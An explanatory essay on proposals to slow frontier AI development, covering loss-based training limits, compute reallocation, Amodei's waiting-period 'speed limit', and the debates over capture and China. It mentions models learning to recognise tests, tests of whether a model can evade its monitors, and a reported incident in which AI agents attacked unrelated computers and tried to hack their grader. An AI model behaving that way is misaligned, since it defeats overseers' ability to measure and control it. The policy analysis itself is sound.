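A limit on pretraining loss would deal with part of the efficiency problem. When a developer finds a better method, its loss falls even if its compute stays the same, so the improvement counts towards the limit. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute. Developers can also forecast the loss of a large run from smaller ones, so they would usually know in advance whether it would breach the limit.

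Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and to stop at each one until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models that lets them continue. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other models read an AI's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become less reliable as loss falls, and models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them. After reaching the first milestone, developers would set another limit.

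Loss is hard to compare between companies because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a 1,000-word passage the same probability, for a total loss of 1,040. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, its loss is 0.80 per token. If the other splits it into 2,000, its loss is 0.52. Under a limit of 0.70, the second company would have to stop training and the first could continue, although their models predict the passage equally well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that this would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because its models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff answered that the numbers are easy to adjust. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would make the losses comparable, as long as everyone tested on the same text.

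Kaplan welcomed the data but raised three objections, which oaoage summarises:

- **Reinforcement learning doesn't show up in the loss.** A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
- **Developers can shift the number.** The loss depends partly on how a company organises its training and formats the test.
- **A limit could make development more dangerous.** Companies would have a reason to take smaller pretrained models and put them through much heavier reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

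The third objection is the most serious, because it means a limit could do harm even if everyone obeyed it. Companies that couldn't improve their pretraining would be tempted to use reinforcement learning even on tasks without a reliable grader. Lorica adds that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures. The first is a capability score for the finished model, such as the ECI. The second tests whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and the third tracks how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside each company would check the results. These measures are closer to the dangers people worry about than pretraining loss is, but they are less precise. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic varied widely with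 the method, so people could easily dispute whether a company had crossed a line. If models learn to recognise tests, as Pachocki expects, the first two measures will also become less reliable. It makes sense to keep loss among the measures, since it is probably the hardest for a model itself to manipulate.

### Good, but second best

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, examined a simple version of Pachocki's plan in which no company trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They concluded that this would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI down.

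One problem with a limit on training loss is that a company could cheat by raising its model's loss without making the model much less useful. For example, it could train the model never to output the letter Z. Because the model would give Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test text would make the loss infinite, yet the model would be almost as useful as before. A less obvious trick would be to train the model to give the correct token a probability of one in a billion on one token in 100. This would raise the average loss by about 0.2, which is roughly the whole improvement in OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Auditors could look for such tricks in the code and data, or train the model briefly to see whether hidden abilities came back. Some cases would stay unclear, for instance if a company replaced next-token prediction with a different training objective.

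They also worry about an *overhang*, progress that companies have made but not yet used. If the limit holds for a year while methods and compute keep improving at their usual rates, the first run after the limit ends could have 30 times the effective compute of the last one before it. Someone could also leak or steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues answer that a delay is still worthwhile unless the burst of progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. Companies might also lift the limit gradually or keep it in place.

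They would still support the plan as it stands if a reasonable third party judged compliance, which Pachocki's post doesn't provide for. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, is more critical and argues that limiting finished models is the wrong approach because research continues in the meantime, and if China stole the results, the slowdown would probably end suddenly.

The AI Futures Project's own proposal would limit capabilities research directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) call on companies to disclose how they divide their compute and have an independent auditor verify the figures. Companies would then move chips from capabilities research to safety work and to serving customers. In an example disclosure, capabilities research takes 64% of the compute. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would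 delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

Greenblatt's formula for software progress suggests that cutting research compute from 64% to 15% of the total would slow progress by roughly half if research labour stayed the same. AIs that do research also run on chips, so if labour fell by the same proportion, progress would slow by about three quarters. Auditors would have trouble classifying some work, such as a safety experiment that also makes models more capable. Idle chips are also an overhang, because a company could switch them back to research in a day. But companies would have fewer new methods in reserve when the limit ended, and they could recover much of the lost research income by selling the spare capacity to customers. Larsen and Dean think a year probably isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to negotiate something more durable.

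### From a pause to a speed limit

Calls to slow scaling are older than these metrics. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which focused on automated AI research rather than the size of training runs. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research.

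Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them would have revealed little about the alignment of later ones. He thinks an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk. His argument about 2023 is fair for alignment research, but governments could have used a pause then to write laws and train inspectors, which didn't require dangerous models.

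Amodei changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate AI research and because, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. In September he proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic countries coordinate on limits, and that the United States seek an agreement with China.

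*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the pacing of frontier development. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the last element would let the government block the training or deployment of a model that had reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

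The speed limit is a waiting period before a company can use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. For a company that takes six months to develop each model and stops all research during the wait, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by 8%, and 60 to 90 days by a third to a half. In practice the company would continue its research with older models, so the slowdown would be smaller. Inspectors can check a wait without agreeing on how to measure intelligence, though they still have to decide which models are new enough to count.

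### Competitors, capture and China

A company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei calls this a substantial delay in a field where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A binding rule removes most of this disadvantage because everyone has to wait. Companies can't easily create such a rule themselves, since some agreements between competitors to slow down may be illegal without government support.

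Critics suspect that a leading company wants rules that protect its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says the proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic, although the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX had supported the September call.

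The suspicion fits some of the proposals better than others. Audits and risk assessments cost small companies proportionally more than large ones, so there is good reason to exempt developers with little compute and less capable models. A waiting period most restricts the developer with the strongest model, so it would be an odd way to protect a lead. Karpf's point about who is in charge is harder to answer. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR access but redacted key evidence. Under a law, a public authority could decide what evaluators see and what they publish.

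The objection about China concerns the size of the American lead, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed American developers by its full length and Chinese developers kept their pace, it would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead, and a second wait would use up as much again. But the lead also depends on hardware, and Amodei wants to keep the export controls that help keep China's share of the world's AI compute small. Chinese developers also learn from American models and papers, so slower progress at the American frontier would probably slow them somewhat too.

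Security may matter more than whether a delay is a few weeks longer or shorter. If a company protects its models and methods poorly while it waits, a rival could obtain most of what the company has learned. This is why Anthropic cited protecting its model weights as a main reason for its delay.

An agreement with China would remove much of the objection, but so far the two governments have only set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A real limit would need inspections in both countries. Inspectors could start with large sites such as Horinger, which are visible from space, but a cluster of a few hundred chips would be almost impossible to find without records of who bought the chips.
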